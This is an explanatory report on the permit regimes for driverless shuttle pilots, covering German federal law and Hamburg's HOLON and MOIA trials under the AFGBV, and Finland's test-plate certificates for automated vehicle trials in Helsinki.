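# Legal and regulatory frameworks for driverless vehicle pilots in Hamburg, Helsinki and Milton Keynes

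## What a driverless bus needs permission for

A driverless bus carries passengers on public roads while a computer system drives. Tests in Europe have centred on small shuttle buses with a safety driver on board, according to *Tieliikenteen automaation edellyttämät lainsäädäntömuutokset Suomessa*, a Finnish transport ministry memorandum on the law of automated driving (Miettinen, Riihelä and Suomento, 2024). The safety driver watches the vehicle while it drives itself and must be ready to take control at once.

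Hamburg, Helsinki and Milton Keynes have run automated shuttles on public streets, each under a different legal framework. Germany has both a statute for driverless operation and a test permit. Finland has issued test permits and special test plates under its ordinary vehicle law. Great Britain relied on a non-statutory code of practice and then, in 2026, opened a scheme for operation without a safety driver. In this report, "pilot" means any time-limited operation of automated vehicles on public roads, with or without a safety driver.

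Road law developed around a human driver, who holds a licence, is responsible for the vehicle's movements and, on a bus, looks after the passengers. Several branches of law place duties on the driver, and removing the driver leaves those duties unassigned. An operator therefore has to deal with each branch in turn, usually with more than one authority.

### Levels of driving automation

Engineers usually classify driving automation on a six-level scale from SAE International, a standards body. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the scale on the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing a destination or departure time. The level depends on who performs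 the task, who responds when something fails, and whether the system works only under certain conditions.

| Level | Name | Who drives while the system is on | Who responds to a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human, with help in either steering or speed | Human | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Human, who watches the road while the system handles steering and speed | Human | Limited |
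| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | Human, at the system's request | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | Unlimited |

From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task are called an automated driving system (ADS). A bus with nobody ready to drive it needs Level 4 in practice, because at that level the ADS must handle its own failures. In SAE International's example, a vehicle whose system develops a fault in a city centre switches on its hazard lights, moves to the side of the road, parks and calls for help. Such a stable stop is called a "minimal risk condition". Stopping in the lane can also count.

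The "limited" conditions in the table are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the ADS is designed to work. An ODD might be a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Level 5 has no such limits, but it has little relevance to bus pilots. Finnish officials think ODD limits will probably remain in their country far into the future, and they describe Nordic weather as one of the difficulties.

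The SAE levels carry less legal weight than their frequent use suggests. SAE International calls them descriptive and technical, and the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do. "Level 4" on a data sheet therefore describes the manufacturer's design intent, which an authority has not necessarily checked. A shuttle designed for Level 4 keeps that level whether or not a safety driver is on board. Miettinen and colleagues report that the United Nations working groups on road traffic and vehicle rules have stopped basing their recent texts on the SAE levels. For rules on the use of vehicles in traffic, the groups under the road traffic forum mainly distinguish systems that assist a human driver from systems that drive.

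### Three arrangements behind one word

*As robots begin to take the wheel in Europe, few are prepared* (Science|Business, 2017) described a "driverless bus" in a Helsinki neighbourhood with a person on board ready to press an emergency brake, which is a safety driver's job. Newspapers, operators and city councils have also used "driverless" for at least two other arrangements, and the law treats them very differently.

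An attendant rides in the vehicle to help with wheelchairs and luggage, answer questions and reassure people, but does not drive and has no duty to watch the road. Under SAE International's definitions, an attendant is a passenger, meaning anyone in the vehicle who has no role in operating it. But if the operator's safety argument depends on the attendant pressing the stop button in time, the attendant is in fact a safety driver. Experts from nine countries, including Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom, took this view in a 2023 draft for a new international instrument. As Miettinen and colleagues summarise it, anyone who monitors the vehicle in immediate, safety-critical readiness to intervene counts as its driver. Work on the draft had slowed by 2024 and it is not binding, but its test is useful for assessing any pilot that advertises an "attendant".

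The third arrangement is remote supervision, in which only passengers are on board and a person in a control room oversees the vehicle. That person can stop or advise the vehicle, but what else they may do differs by country. Germany requires a natural person, called the technical supervisor, to oversee a driverless vehicle.

Control room staff may provide remote assistance or drive the vehicle remotely. In remote assistance, the human supplies information or advice and the ADS goes on driving. In an example from SAE International, a shuttle stops for an object too large to drive over, and the remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, the human steers and brakes in real time over a data link, which SAE International does not count as automation. A law that requires a driver may be easier to reconcile with remote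 driving than with remote assistance, because a remote driver is still a driver. The 2023 draft covered both. For any vehicle with no driver inside, it required at least that someone keep a general watch on the vehicle's condition, position and interior, get help when necessary, and be able to talk to the passengers, the emergency services and other road users.

### The four permissions

Every pilot needs permission for the vehicle, for whoever or whatever counts as its driver, for the streets, and for carrying passengers. Sometimes one document covers two of these. *Joint Legal Implementation Roadmap for Finland and Germany* (Ellner, Hartwig and colleagues, 2018), a comparison by a German research institute and Finland's transport safety agency, describes vehicle registration, the operator's personal qualifications and passenger transport as separate bodies of law in both countries. Permission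 to use the streets came through the conditions of the vehicle's permit. Much of the detail has changed since, but the division is still a good guide.

**The vehicle.** Ordinary bus models go through type approval, in which an authority certifies that the model meets the technical rules. Owners can then register each copy without a separate examination. Shuttles fit badly into rules that assume a driver's seat. Ellner and colleagues counted the German requirements for steering wheels, mirrors and mechanical brakes among the hurdles. Shuttle projects usually use a test permit instead, which lets an organisation use a vehicle on public roads for development or trials without full approval.

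For the ADS itself, authorities increasingly look for a safety case, a structured body of argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts the safety case with a fixed performance threshold. An inspector can check a mirror by measuring it, but no single measurement shows that a system drives competently. The evidence also has to match the stated use, because driving at 20 km/h in a dry business park shows little about whether the system is safe in a bus lane in January.

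National law has to specify who holds the driver's duties while the automated driving system (ADS) is on. In 2018, German law treated the on-board operator, or safety driver, as the driver and required a category D1 (minibus) licence for a five-metre, 3.5-tonne shuttle with ten passenger places. If there is no operator on board, the legislature must either assign the duties to someone else or accept that the ADS fulfils them.

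The manufacturer defines the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself, but an authority decides on the operating area, the streets where it may run. A shuttle may be technically able to handle every 30 km/h street in a district but have permission for only six of them. Authorities can also control the operating area through the conditions of a test permit. German authorities could attach geographic limits, and Finnish applicants had to name the roads in their trial plan.

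Carrying the public is a regulated trade whether or not the bus has a driver. Ellner and colleagues explain that in Germany a regular service needed a passenger transport permit even if nobody paid a fare. Finnish law set requirements for the applicant's competence, solvency and tax record, none of which concern sensors or software.

Suppose an operator wants to run a ten-seat shuttle from a railway station to a hospital three kilometres away. The authority accepts the vehicle, so the operator can put plates on it. If national law requires a driver, the shuttle must still carry a licensed person, however good the ADS is.

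Suppose the law accepts the ADS in place of a driver, but the approved operating area ends one junction short of the hospital. The shuttle has to turn round there, even though the junction is well within its ODD. If the authority later adds the junction, the shuttle can drive the whole route empty, but the operator needs a passenger licence before it can carry the public. Even a bus company that already holds this licence cannot use it to put an unapproved vehicle on the road.

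The four permissions remain separate even when an operator holds all of them. If a burst water main closes the main street and the diversion runs outside the operating area, a human bus driver can follow the signs, but the shuttle has to wait, or the operator takes it out of service until the authority amends the permission.

### The Vienna Convention and its driver

Permission to operate without a driver depends partly on international law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic harmonises traffic rules so that people and vehicles can cross borders, and Article 8(1) requires every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles to have a driver. Germany ratified the convention in 1978 and Finland in 1985. The United Kingdom signed it in 1968 but ratified it only in 2018, according to the list of parties in the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic*.

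Governments and lawyers disagreed about how much Article 8 ruled out. Ellner and colleagues treated it as one reason why a driverless vehicle could not get an ordinary operating licence in Germany. The British government read it more loosely. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* maintained that the 1968 convention and the 1949 Geneva convention, which has the same driver rule, were already flexible enough to allow the safe use of automated vehicles.

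An amendment has since eased most of this dispute. The UN's road traffic forum adopted it in September 2020, and it took effect on 14 July 2022 because fewer than the third of parties needed to block it objected within the twelve months allowed. The new Article 34 bis keeps the driver rule but deems it satisfied while the vehicle uses an ADS that complies with two sets of law. The first is domestic technical regulations and any applicable international instruments on vehicles and their parts, and the second is domestic legislation on how the vehicle operates. The official wording, which the UK government laid before Parliament, defines an ADS by its "dynamic control" of the vehicle on a sustained basis, a concept close to SAE International's driving task.

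The final sentence of Article 34 bis limits the article to countries that have such national rules in force. The article therefore removes a treaty objection to driverless buses but does not authorise them. National legislatures decide whether to do that, so an operator cannot rely on the article in a country without the necessary law.

The three countries stand to the amendment in different ways:

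- **Germany** already has national legislation of the kind that Article 34 bis presupposes. A vehicle that meets the German rules for driverless operation can satisfy the convention without a human driver.
- **Finland** brought the amendment into force by government decree in 2022, but the notes to the decree stated that automated driving would need more detailed rules in an act of parliament. In March 2024 Miettinen and colleagues wrote that Finnish law still required a driver who was responsible for the vehicle. They found it unclear whether that driver could even switch on an ADS on a public road outside a test.
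- **The United Kingdom** took a leading part in proposing the amendment and regarded it as a clarification. The Department for Transport saw no need for new legislation in order to accept it, although the government was already planning a wider legal framework, which became the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

The 1949 convention remains unamended. The British memorandum mentions no pressure among its parties for a change.

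### Who decides what

Within the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) oversees the traffic conventions, which contain the driver rule, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) writes technical rules for vehicles. On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the first global rules for ADS. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system. The GlobalAutoRegs database lists the new UN Regulation as number 185, with buses in its scope.

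Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that they would do so in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the UN Regulation, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still allowed parties to the underlying 1958 Agreement to declare that they disagreed or would not apply it.

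EU Regulation 2018/858 sets the rules for vehicle type approval and is binding in Germany and Finland. It incorporates UN regulations into the EU system, so manufacturers can build to one set of requirements (European Commission, 2025). Great Britain runs its own type approval scheme, but the EU scheme applies in Northern Ireland.

Type approval leaves national governments to decide whether an ADS may replace a driver, who is responsible for how it drives in traffic, and what a company must show before it carries the public. National governments also create the test permits, which national agencies usually issue. In Germany the agency is the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), and in Finland it is Traficom, the transport and communications agency.

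Cities come last in this order, though a pilot rarely goes ahead without them. A city may own the kerb where the shuttle stops, run the traffic lights or pay for the service, but it cannot waive a vehicle standard or declare that software is a driver. Its other powers depend on its constitutional position. Hamburg is a federal state as well as a city, Helsinki is a municipality within a regional transport authority, and Milton Keynes has a single-tier council, which holds the powers that county and district councils split elsewhere in England.

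## Hamburg: the federal test permit and approval for driverless operation

Hochbahn, Hamburg's city-owned transport company, tested a small electric shuttle called HEAT (Hamburg Electric Autonomous Transportation) in the HafenCity district between 2019 and 2021. Germany had no law on driverless vehicles when the tests began. The shuttle carried a safety driver, and the project needed individual exemptions from the ordinary vehicle rules.

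Until the federal rules changed in 2022, only state authorities approved tests of this kind, according to KBA's *Testing approval*. They did so under sections 19(6) and 70 of the Road Traffic Licensing Regulations (StVZO), which contain Germany's technical rules for vehicles. Section 19(6) allows a manufacturer to keep a vehicle's existing approval while modifying it for tests. Section 70 allows a state authority to exempt an applicant from particular technical rules. The developer had to request an exemption from each rule that the shuttle could not meet.

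An exemption was workable for one vehicle on a short route. But it only determined which rules a particular shuttle did not have to follow, and manufacturers still had no standard for what a driverless vehicle must be able to do. An exemption also could not remove the traffic law requirement for a driver.

### The 2021 Act and the 2022 ordinance

Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, amended the Road Traffic Act (StVG) in July 2021 to allow driverless operation. In its bill, the government argued that Germany needed national rules because harmonised international ones did not exist. A committee amendment allowed companies that had already applied for an operating permit with an exemption to continue their procedures.

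The new provisions are sections 1d to 1l. In the text published by the justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz), section 1d defines a "motor vehicle with an autonomous driving function" as one that can perform the driving task by itself, without a driver, in a defined operating area, and that has the equipment listed in section 1e. German law uses "automated" only for functions that still involve a driver, which sections 1a and 1b cover.

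Section 1e contains the technical requirements. Among other things, the vehicle must obey traffic law without a driver. It must stop in a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, if its radio link to the technical supervisor fails, or if someone gains unauthorised access to that link. Section 1f divides the continuing duties between the manufacturer, the technical supervisor and the keeper (*Halter*), the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account. The remaining sections cover data, functions activated after a vehicle's approval, testing, the power to issue ordinances, military and emergency vehicles, and an official evaluation of the law.

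The Act leaves most of the procedure to an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. It took effect on 1 July 2022. In the draft, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the government described its aim as creating the conditions for regular operation. The AFGBV also moved test permits from the states to the KBA.

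An operator can now choose between a test permit and regular driverless operation. The second route takes three separate decisions.

| Decision | Applicant | Main evidence | Decision-maker | Duration under the AFGBV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test permit | Keeper | Approved base vehicle, development concept, permanent monitoring | KBA | Normally up to four years, with two-year extensions |
| Operating permit | Manufacturer | Safety and IT security concepts, operating manual, test scenarios | KBA | No fixed term |
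| Operating area approval | Keeper | Operating permit, digital map, staff and equipment | Authority named by state law | No fixed term |
| Registration | Keeper | Operating permit, operating area approval, liability insurance | Registration authority | Ends if the operating area approval ends |

### The test permit

Anyone who tests automated or autonomous driving functions on public roads needs a test permit under section 1i of the Act and section 16 of the AFGBV. The vehicle's keeper applies to the KBA for the permit.

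The keeper must first have a vehicle with type approval or individual approval, and must have added the driving functions after that approval. A company that converts an ordinary van can rely on the van's type approval, but the developer of a purpose-built shuttle must get the shuttle itself approved before applying for the test permit.

The main document in the application is a development concept. In it the keeper describes the modifications already made, those still planned and the functions to be tested, and shows that the technology meets the current state of the art. The keeper must also commit to supplying non-personal data on the tests, including:

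- when the system was switched on and off
- how often someone approved an alternative manoeuvre
- error records, with the software version
- weather, speed and acceleration.

The KBA may use this data to judge road safety and to develop the rules further, but must delete it once the official evaluation of the law is complete. The keeper and everyone else involved in the tests must be knowledgeable and reliable.

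A driver must constantly monitor the vehicle if its function is automated, or a technical supervisor on site must do so if it is autonomous. It must also be possible to switch the system off at any time and to override it on the spot. In Hamburg's pilots, a safety driver does this job from inside the vehicle.

The KBA can exempt a test vehicle from many requirements, including the technical requirements of section 1e and most of the AFGBV, but it cannot waive section 16, which contains the rule on permanent monitoring. An operator therefore cannot turn a test permit into permission for unattended operation by requesting a further exemption. Extending the permit gives the operator more time to test, but a person must still be on site.

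Parliament widened the KBA's powers slightly in 2026. The Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) contains the version the Bundestag passed on 26 March. The law allows the KBA to also exempt test vehicles from the StVZO, the technical rules for which earlier projects needed exemptions from a state authority. It also removes wording that tied the permit to vehicle systems, parts and their stages of development, so section 16 now refers simply to testing or developing driving functions.

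A test permit normally runs for no more than four years. The KBA must extend it by two years at a time if the conditions are still met and nothing in the tests so far is a reason to refuse. If a third party's court challenge suspends the permit, it runs longer by the number of days lost.

A test vehicle can be registered without an approved operating area. This makes the test permit much quicker to use across several cities, because the keeper does not have to agree an operating area with each state first.

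### The operating permit

The manufacturer applies to the KBA for the operating permit, which certifies that the vehicle can drive without a driver in the conditions it was built for. The AFGBV requires the manufacturer to declare that the vehicle meets the functional requirements and will continue to meet them as its parts age. The manufacturer submits this declaration with an operating manual, a functional safety concept, an IT security concept, a description of the driving function and a catalogue of test scenarios. If a test cannot reproduce certain weather or road conditions, the manufacturer must supply other evidence that the vehicle can handle them.

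Many of the functional requirements in Annex 1 are things a competent driver does, such as keeping a safe distance, recognising emergency vehicles and allowing for worn lane markings. Others set numerical limits. When giving way, the vehicle must stay more than three seconds from a predicted collision with whoever has priority, unless the manufacturer can justify and document a different value. A bus that carries standing or unbelted passengers may not normally accelerate at more than 2.4 metres per second squared on level ground.

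The annex also covers the rare case in which the vehicle can save its occupants only by endangering other people's lives. The manufacturer may not rank those people's protection below that of the occupants.

The test cases must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than vehicles driven by people, and the manufacturer must justify the test cases' coverage to the KBA with validation or empirical data. During the tests, examiners may deliberately cause equipment faults and take the vehicle outside its intended operating area.

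The KBA can do this work itself or commission an officially recognised expert or a technical service. It also inspects a vehicle, supplied free of charge, to see whether the manufacturer has carried out the documented IT security measures.

An operating permit has no fixed term, but the KBA can attach conditions at any time and check later whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements. Any modification to the vehicle needs the KBA's approval before use. The wording makes no exception for software, so it seems to include updates that change how the vehicle drives. This requirement could matter more than the original application for a developer that revises its software every few weeks.

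The KBA must revoke the permit if, for example, the manufacturer has withheld important data or the vehicle may endanger people. It can suspend the permit while it investigates, and the vehicles may not run during the suspension.

### The operating area

Once the vehicle has its operating permit, the keeper must choose an operating area and ask the competent authority under state law to approve it. In Hamburg this authority is part of the city's own administration, while in a large state it may be a regional office.

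The application includes a digital map of the road network and a description of the service and its operating conditions. The keeper must also prove that someone can deactivate the ADS or approve a manoeuvre at any time, anywhere in the area. A gap in radio coverage on a street is therefore a problem for the application even if the bus could drive there safely.

Under the AFGBV the authority may approve the area only if it finds that:

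1. according to its operating permit, the vehicle can handle the driving task there by itself
2. the roads along the route meet the technical requirements in the operating permit
3. the service will not impair the safety and flow of traffic, or endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does
4. no other public interest, such as protection from noise and emissions, stands in the way.

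In the third test, the local authority compares the added danger with the normal risk on those particular roads, whereas the KBA assesses whether the vehicle is safe in general. A vehicle could pass the KBA's test and still be unsuitable for a junction with poor visibility. The local authority can commission an expert report on the roads or require the keeper to pay for one.

One approval can cover several identical vehicles. Unless the affected municipality is itself the decision-maker, the authority must consult it but does not need its consent. If an operating area crosses a state border, as it would for a service from Hamburg into neighbouring Schleswig-Holstein, each state must approve its own part after consulting the other. The federal government's road company decides for federal motorways.

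The authority can add conditions at any time, including an initial ban on carrying passengers or goods, so an operator with every technical approval might still have to run the buses empty for a period. If roadworks make part of the network unsuitable, the authority can suspend the approval until the keeper shows that the vehicles can still operate safely. It must revoke the approval if it learns that a vehicle has used its autonomous function outside the area.

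### Registration and daily operation

The keeper can register the vehicle after obtaining the operating permit, the area approval and liability insurance. The registration certificate records the permit, the area approval and the restriction to the approved area. If the area approval ends, the keeper must take the vehicle out of service without delay, so a driverless bus in Germany cannot keep its normal registration while the operator looks for a new city.

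Registration also starts a demanding maintenance schedule. Every day before service, the keeper must arrange a test drive of each vehicle and then a check of its brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and safety systems. A full inspection following the operating manual is due every 90 days, and the general roadworthiness inspection every six months. The people responsible need training from the manufacturer and either a master mechanic's qualification or a relevant technical degree or diploma with three years' experience. The daily drives and checks offset some of the labour saved by removing the drivers.

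### The technical supervisor

The technical supervisor usually works in a control room and does not drive the vehicle or watch it continuously. The supervisor's main duties under Section 1f of the Act are to assess and approve manoeuvres the system proposes, deactivate the system when it signals the need, evaluate messages about the vehicle's condition, and contact the passengers when the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

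If a delivery van blocks the lane and the shuttle can pass only by crossing a solid line, the ADS may not break the rule on its own. The shuttle stops and sends the supervisor a proposed manoeuvre with the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the ADS carries out the manoeuvre itself, but it must not do so if it detects that this would endanger someone. The supervisor's power is close to remote assistance as SAE defines it. Germany regulates real-time remote driving separately, in an ordinance that took effect in December 2025.

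Under the AFGBV, a person may manually steer a driverless vehicle from outside only at walking pace and from no more than six metres away. The manufacturer must enforce that distance by technical means. To be driven manually at higher speeds, the vehicle must have a driver's seat with a person in it.

Because of this limit, an operator in Hamburg would need staff who can reach a broken-down shuttle quickly, in addition to its control-room staff. The supervisor must investigate why the vehicle entered a minimal risk condition before allowing it to leave that condition. If the cause was a defect, a human has to take over the driving until the defect is repaired, and nobody can do that from a control room. If the stopped shuttle is endangering traffic, it has to leave the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

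The qualifications are unusually high for a job in public transport. The supervisor must:

- hold a degree or state-certified technician's diploma in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
- complete the manufacturer's training for the vehicle
- hold a driving licence for the vehicle's class
- pass a reliability check, which a person with more than three penalty points fails.

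An experienced bus driver without the technical diploma could not be the supervisor, but the supervisor can delegate tasks to assistants who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train the assistants every year, and the training must end with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Assistants who drive manually or approve manoeuvres also need the right class of licence. A workable control room would probably have one or a few engineers and a larger group of former drivers and dispatchers, and the engineers would still be responsible for documenting the assistants' training.

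The section on technical supervisors sets no maximum number of vehicles per person. How many one supervisor can handle depends on how often the vehicles need help. The operator can measure this in a pilot with a safety driver in every vehicle, before having to rely on the figure.

### ALIKE and the HOLON urban

Hamburg's largest current pilot, ALIKE, uses the test route. The project began in October 2023 to develop a system for booking automated minibuses as part of public transport. The federal government provided half of its 52 million euro budget. polisMOBILITY's *Hamburg tests autonomous buses in city traffic* describes a planned area from the Stadtpark to the Elbe and from Schlump to Wandsbek, with up to 20 vehicles of two types. Passengers share on-demand rides with no fixed route.

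Hochbahn uses the HOLON urban, a purpose-built electric shuttle for up to 15 passengers. According to Hochbahn, it is five metres long and can reach 60 km/h. It has an automatic ramp and a secured wheelchair space. The first one arrived in Hamburg in August 2025, and technical tests were due to begin in late summer, according to Hochbahn's *ALIKE* (2025). Benteler, the car parts group behind HOLON, said the test drives would be based at a new depot in Barmbek.

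On 13 November 2025 the partners announced that the KBA had approved automated driving tests of the HOLON urban with a safety driver. Future Transport News' *HOLON receives approval for autonomous testing in Germany* identifies the legal basis as section 16 of the AFGBV. The permit covers federal, state and district roads throughout Germany, but not motorways. According to Hochbahn, it runs until the end of 2026, with an option to extend. That is a little over a year, compared with the four years the KBA can normally grant.

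The permit applies nationwide, but the trial is confined to a test area in Hamburg. Urban Transport Magazine's *HOLON and HOCHBAHN receive approval for autonomous driving* puts that area at about 37 square kilometres and reports that development engineers would ride along with the safety driver. The project partners chose the area for the trial, and it is not an approved operating area in the sense of the AFGBV. The permit would allow HOLON to test the same model in another city without a new map.

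To run the HOLON urban in Hamburg with nobody on site, the companies would have to start the approval process for driverless operation from the beginning. HOLON, as manufacturer, would apply for the operating permit. If Hochbahn were the keeper, it would then propose an operating area for approval, appoint a technical supervisor and set up the control room. Experience from ALIKE could supply evidence for both applications, but the test permit does not convert into either approval.

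### MOIA and the position in late 2026

The other ALIKE operator is MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-pooling subsidiary. It uses the ID. Buzz AD, an automated version of Volkswagen's electric van that carries up to four passengers in the project.

MOIA opened its service to the public first. From 15 July 2026, selected residents who had registered could book rides in its app, according to trend's *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen* (2026). Popa's *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (2026) reported that the rides were free. The vans served Winterhude, Barmbek and Wandsbek with a safety driver on board, according to Radio Hamburg's *Moia bietet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen an*.

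By early December more than 1,000 people could book a ride, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*. This figure counts eligible users, not journeys, so it gives little idea of how much driving the vans have done with passengers. MOIA said the tests were running to plan and that it intended to admit more users gradually.

Hochbahn is further behind. In November 2025 the partners expected the HOLON urban to carry its first passengers in the second half of 2026. Radio Hamburg now reports that Hochbahn employees should be able to ride from January 2027 if all goes well, followed by selected members of the public. The company has clearance for rides with test groups, but the original test permit expires at the end of 2026, so rides in January also depend on an extension or a new permit.

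ALIKE was due to end in October 2026, but MOIA says the project now runs until the end of June 2027. MOIA and Hochbahn each have ten vehicles in it. Three years after the project began, the public can ride in automated vans in Hamburg, but all the vehicles in both fleets still have safety drivers.

Volkswagen plans to start series production of the ID. Buzz AD at its Hanover plant in 2027, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026). Even if the vehicle is approved, MOIA would need an approved operating area before it could remove the safety drivers from its Hamburg vans.

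### Industry complaints and the 2026 amendment

Manufacturers and technology companies complain most about how operating areas are approved. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, calls for updated and binding guidance so that authorities decide consistently and applicants can plan. Bitkom wants a single national body, such as the KBA, to approve operating areas in the medium term, and approvals valid throughout the EU in the long term. It also asks for a simpler procedure for extending an existing area and more practical rules on technical supervision.

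CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, has similar aims. In its entry in the federal parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister), *Unterstützung autonome Fahrzeuge in Deutschland zuzulassen* (2025), it asks for rules that apply across state borders and an operating area approval that is proportionate and economically workable.

Both organisations represent companies that would benefit from faster approvals, but the procedure does create the difficulty they describe. A manufacturer can obtain one operating permit for a whole model, but its customers must then satisfy a different authority in each state. Two authorities could reach different conclusions about similar junctions because the suitability tests leave room for judgement.

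Moving the decision to the KBA would make practice more uniform, but the decision would draw on less local knowledge, such as when a school lets out onto a particular street or when a bridge will close for repairs. Binding national criteria, applied by the states, would address much of the inconsistency without moving the decision. More uniform practice would help a service operating only in Hamburg less than a company planning services in ten states, because the Hamburg service already deals with a single state administration for most of its streets.

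The federal government proposed narrower changes in 2026. Its bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), presented them as a contribution to Germany's position as a location for autonomous driving. The bill changed the wording on test permits and amended section 1e so that an EU type approval can replace the national operating permit. The KBA supported other parts of the bill, and its statement to parliament described the 2021 Act and the AFGBV as giving Germany an innovative pioneering role.

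The resulting act, dated 12 May 2026, changed only section 16 of the AFGBV and left the procedure for operating areas unchanged. The sections on area approval and registration still refer to the national operating permit or an equivalent approval from another European state. Until the government aligns them with the amended Act, an authority that receives an application based on an EU type approval will have to read the two together. State authorities also still approve operating areas, a decision Bitkom wanted to centralise, so a manufacturer with a European approval still has to find a keeper who can get the area approved.

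## Helsinki: test plates and the rule that a vehicle must have a driver

Helsinki has had automated shuttles on its public streets since 2016, although Finland has no equivalent of Germany's statute on driverless operation. Testers use test plates, a long-standing part of ordinary vehicle law that garages and dealers also use to move unregistered cars. The plates make an unapproved vehicle legal on the road, but traffic law still requires it to have a driver. Finnish law does not specify where that driver must be, so operators have more freedom than in Hamburg, where someone must be on site during a test.

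### The test plate certificate

Traficom grants test plate certificates under section 116 of the Vehicles Act. Only organisations can apply, and they must make, sell, equip or repair vehicles, run transport services, or carry out research on vehicles. The Traficom presentation *Testing automated vehicles in Finland* (Jälkö, 2023) lists state and local government bodies among the possible applicants. A city, bus company or university could therefore hold the plates for a pilot.

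Traficom's *Instructions for test plate certificate holders* (2025) allow employees and contractors to use the plates on the holder's behalf but forbid lending them to another company. The holder must make sure the driver follows the rules. When a city, a software firm and a bus operator run a pilot together, they have to decide early which of them will take that responsibility.

Companies must take out test plate insurance before they apply for a certificate, according to *Applying for a test plate certificate for a vehicle*, a page on Suomi.fi, the Finnish public services portal. The application costs 230 euros and Traficom takes a few weeks to process it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Finland*, a country profile last updated in July 2024. An applicant with only a general idea will wait longer than one with a finished plan.

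If the vehicle has an ADS, section 116a sets out what the application must contain. Parliament added this section in a revision of the Vehicles Act, and Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 290/2022 vp* (2022) contains the adopted text. It requires information on:

- the applicant
- the vehicles and their automation systems
- the drivers and users
- the trial area
- the research plan
- how the applicant will ensure safety
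- the dates and duration
- data collection
- anything else that matters to the trial.

Traficom had already been asking for these details. The Finnish government said in its bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi ajoneuvolain muuttamisesta sekä siihen liittyviksi laeiksi*, that it wanted to give the agency a legal right to them while keeping the procedure flexible.

The bill also describes a good trial plan, in which the applicant explains which technical, commercial or driver-related questions the trial should answer. The applicant includes maps and routes for the area and identifies difficult places, such as busy roads, complex junctions and streets with many cyclists. The government advised applicants to discuss the plan with municipal officials and the police beforehand and to report the outcome to Traficom. The country profile lists a further requirement, which is confirmation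 from the road operator or notice to it. In Germany, by contrast, regular driverless operation needs a separate approval of the operating area.

If there is a safety driver, the plan must also cover that person's duties in an emergency, how they take control from the system, and what happens if they cannot. If there is none, the applicant must explain how it will keep the trial safe. Anyone who drives the test vehicle needs a licence for its class and training on its automation.

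The applicant's risk assessment identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely each event is and describes the precautions, with particular attention to pedestrians and cyclists. Connected Automated Driving specifies that the assessment must cover the vehicle, each stretch of road and the whole test procedure. The applicant is responsible for validating safety and does so by self-assessment. Traficom discusses the plan in detail, but the quality of the evidence depends heavily on the applicant's competence and on how critically the agency questions it.

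### Renewal, suspension and the final report

A certificate is valid for one year. Traficom renews it automatically if the holder pays the insurance fee and does not cancel the certificate. The trial has its own start and end dates, which the applicant gives in the application.

Even with automatic renewal, the holder must send Traficom the information again if the trial changes significantly or if the holder starts a new one with the same plates. The government's examples of significant changes were a new vehicle, a new test plan and different conditions of time or place. Continuing a summer pilot into the snowy season would probably count as a significant change.

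Traficom can suspend a trial at once if it differs materially from the application, or if it has caused danger or disrupted traffic and continuing unchanged would increase the risk to other road users. The holder then has to explain what happened, and may resume after showing that the trial can continue safely. Ordinary test plate certificates have no such procedure. Under section 116, Traficom can only revoke them, which is a heavy penalty for a fault the tester could fix in a week.

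The holder must report the results within three months of the end of the trial, or once a year at renewal if the trial continues. The holder cannot withhold information from Traficom on the grounds that it is a trade secret. The agency publishes the results, although holders can mark the parts they consider confidential and the law on official secrecy protects business secrets. The government wanted publication to spare later testers from investigating the same questions, but acknowledged in the bill that it could weaken companies' incentives to invest.

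According to Connected Automated Driving, Finland does not require a test vehicle to record data or carry a black box. The test report is therefore largely the tester's own account. German vehicle keepers, by contrast, must commit to supplying specified categories of data.

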